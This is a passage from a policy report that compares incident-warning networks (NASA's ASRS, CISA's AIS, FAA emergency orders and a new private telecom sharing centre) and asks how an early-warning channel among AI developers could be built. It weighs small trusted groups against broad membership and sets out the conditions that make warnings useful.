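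The small part of the list related to COVID-19 was the most valuable, because existing defences already covered only 25.1% of its domains, compared with 58.4% of the domains on the whole list. The volunteers added the most value where they knew something that the established companies didn't, but the check tended to exclude those domains. An AI channel that waited for a second developer to confirm every alert would have the same problem with new kinds of incident.

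### Why eight telecom companies started again

In May 2026, eight large US telecom companies, including AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile, announced a private information-sharing centre, the C2 ISAC. Their existing industry centre has been part of the federal government since 1984. Mark Clancy, T-Mobile's chief security officer, told Cybersecurity Dive that the companies had been "too restrictive" in what they shared there. They held back signs of minor activity that turned out to be part of larger attacks. The need for direct contact became clearer after Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage campaign against telecom networks.

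The new centre keeps government agencies out of its discussions. Clancy expects this to make members share earlier and rougher information, because companies review messages more carefully when officials will read them. In Fierce Network's *Big 3 join cable in new cybersecurity collaboration*, he compares the centre to a phone tree in which one company describes what it is seeing and asks whether anyone else sees it too. The members aim to share information in near real time, then pass the useful parts to the government.

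In one such exchange, T-Mobile found telltale signs of SIM boxes, devices that send spam calls and messages through mobile networks, and shared these signs with its competitors, who then found and blocked boxes on their own networks. A box may be on one company's network while its controlling server is on another's, so neither company sees the whole operation. This happened before the new centre opened, through the old centre and direct contacts between companies, so the old arrangements were of some use. The account comes from a participant and gives no figures for how much spam was stopped.

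It is too early to tell whether the private centre works better, and eight companies may be too few. Clancy says the centre won't be fully effective until more of the industry joins.

### Small groups and broad membership

| Network | Who can send a warning | What happens before it goes out | Speed | Evidence that recipients acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Anyone in aviation | Experts read and select | Days | Corrected charts, markings and procedures |
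| FAA emergency orders | The regulator | Officials decide | About a day in the 2024 case | Airlines grounded and inspected aircraft |
| AIS | 105 participants in 2024 | Mostly automatic checks | Real time | A few users call it useful |
| C2 ISAC | Eight companies | Members talk directly | Near real time, as an aim | None yet |

AIS's troubles more likely stem from how little it filters warnings than from its broad membership, since ASRS is open to far more people and has lasted 50 years. In February 2026, NASA's analysts issued one alert for every 246 reports they received, and addressed each alert to someone who could act on it. AIS sends almost everything to everyone and leaves recipients to sort it. CISA officials told the auditors that recipients' main difficulty was picking out the warnings relevant to their own industry.

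Accepting reports from many sources also catches incidents that a small group would miss. Wei and Heim, who compared the nine industries, cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and birds or other wildlife were reported to the FAA. Most reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%.

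The main advantage of a small group is that its members are more candid. The two leading figures in the telecom centre knew each other from earlier jobs in finance, which helped them get it started. Thousands of strangers can't trust each other that way, and because AIS hides the sender's identity, a recipient can't judge a warning by who sent it.

AI developers could combine the two. The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum could exchange rough early warnings, and a hub could then send a shorter version to testers, deployers and smaller developers, much as the telecom companies plan to do with the government. The second step would have mattered most in July 2026, because AISI and Irregular were outside the Forum. That step would also need a deadline, or the Forum could become the kind of bottleneck that Galloway and colleagues found.

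### How far the same conditions hold for AI

The useful exchanges in both industries shared some features, but there are too few cases to say which mattered most. The recipient usually had the same problem as the sender or could fix it. AI developers meet this condition better than the others, as Anthropic's search in July showed.

Senders also had little reason to fear the recipients. NASA can't punish a pilot, and the telecom companies did not let officials take part. AI developers would have more to fear, because their alerts would go to competitors and perhaps also to federal officials.

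Someone also had to separate the useful warnings from the rest. AI developers have no staffed organization for this, but they would need a much smaller one than aviation's. The example channel described earlier carried about ten alerts a year, so an on-call engineer could read each one as it arrived. A shortage of experts would be a problem only if the channel also accepted thousands of reports from the public.

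Finally, a network needs enough regular contributors to survive losing one. ASRS receives reports from thousands of people, while AIS lost most of its volume when a single agency left. An AI alert network would be closer to AIS, because many of the known incidents of 2026 involved OpenAI or Anthropic. It could lose much of its value if either company stopped sending alerts.
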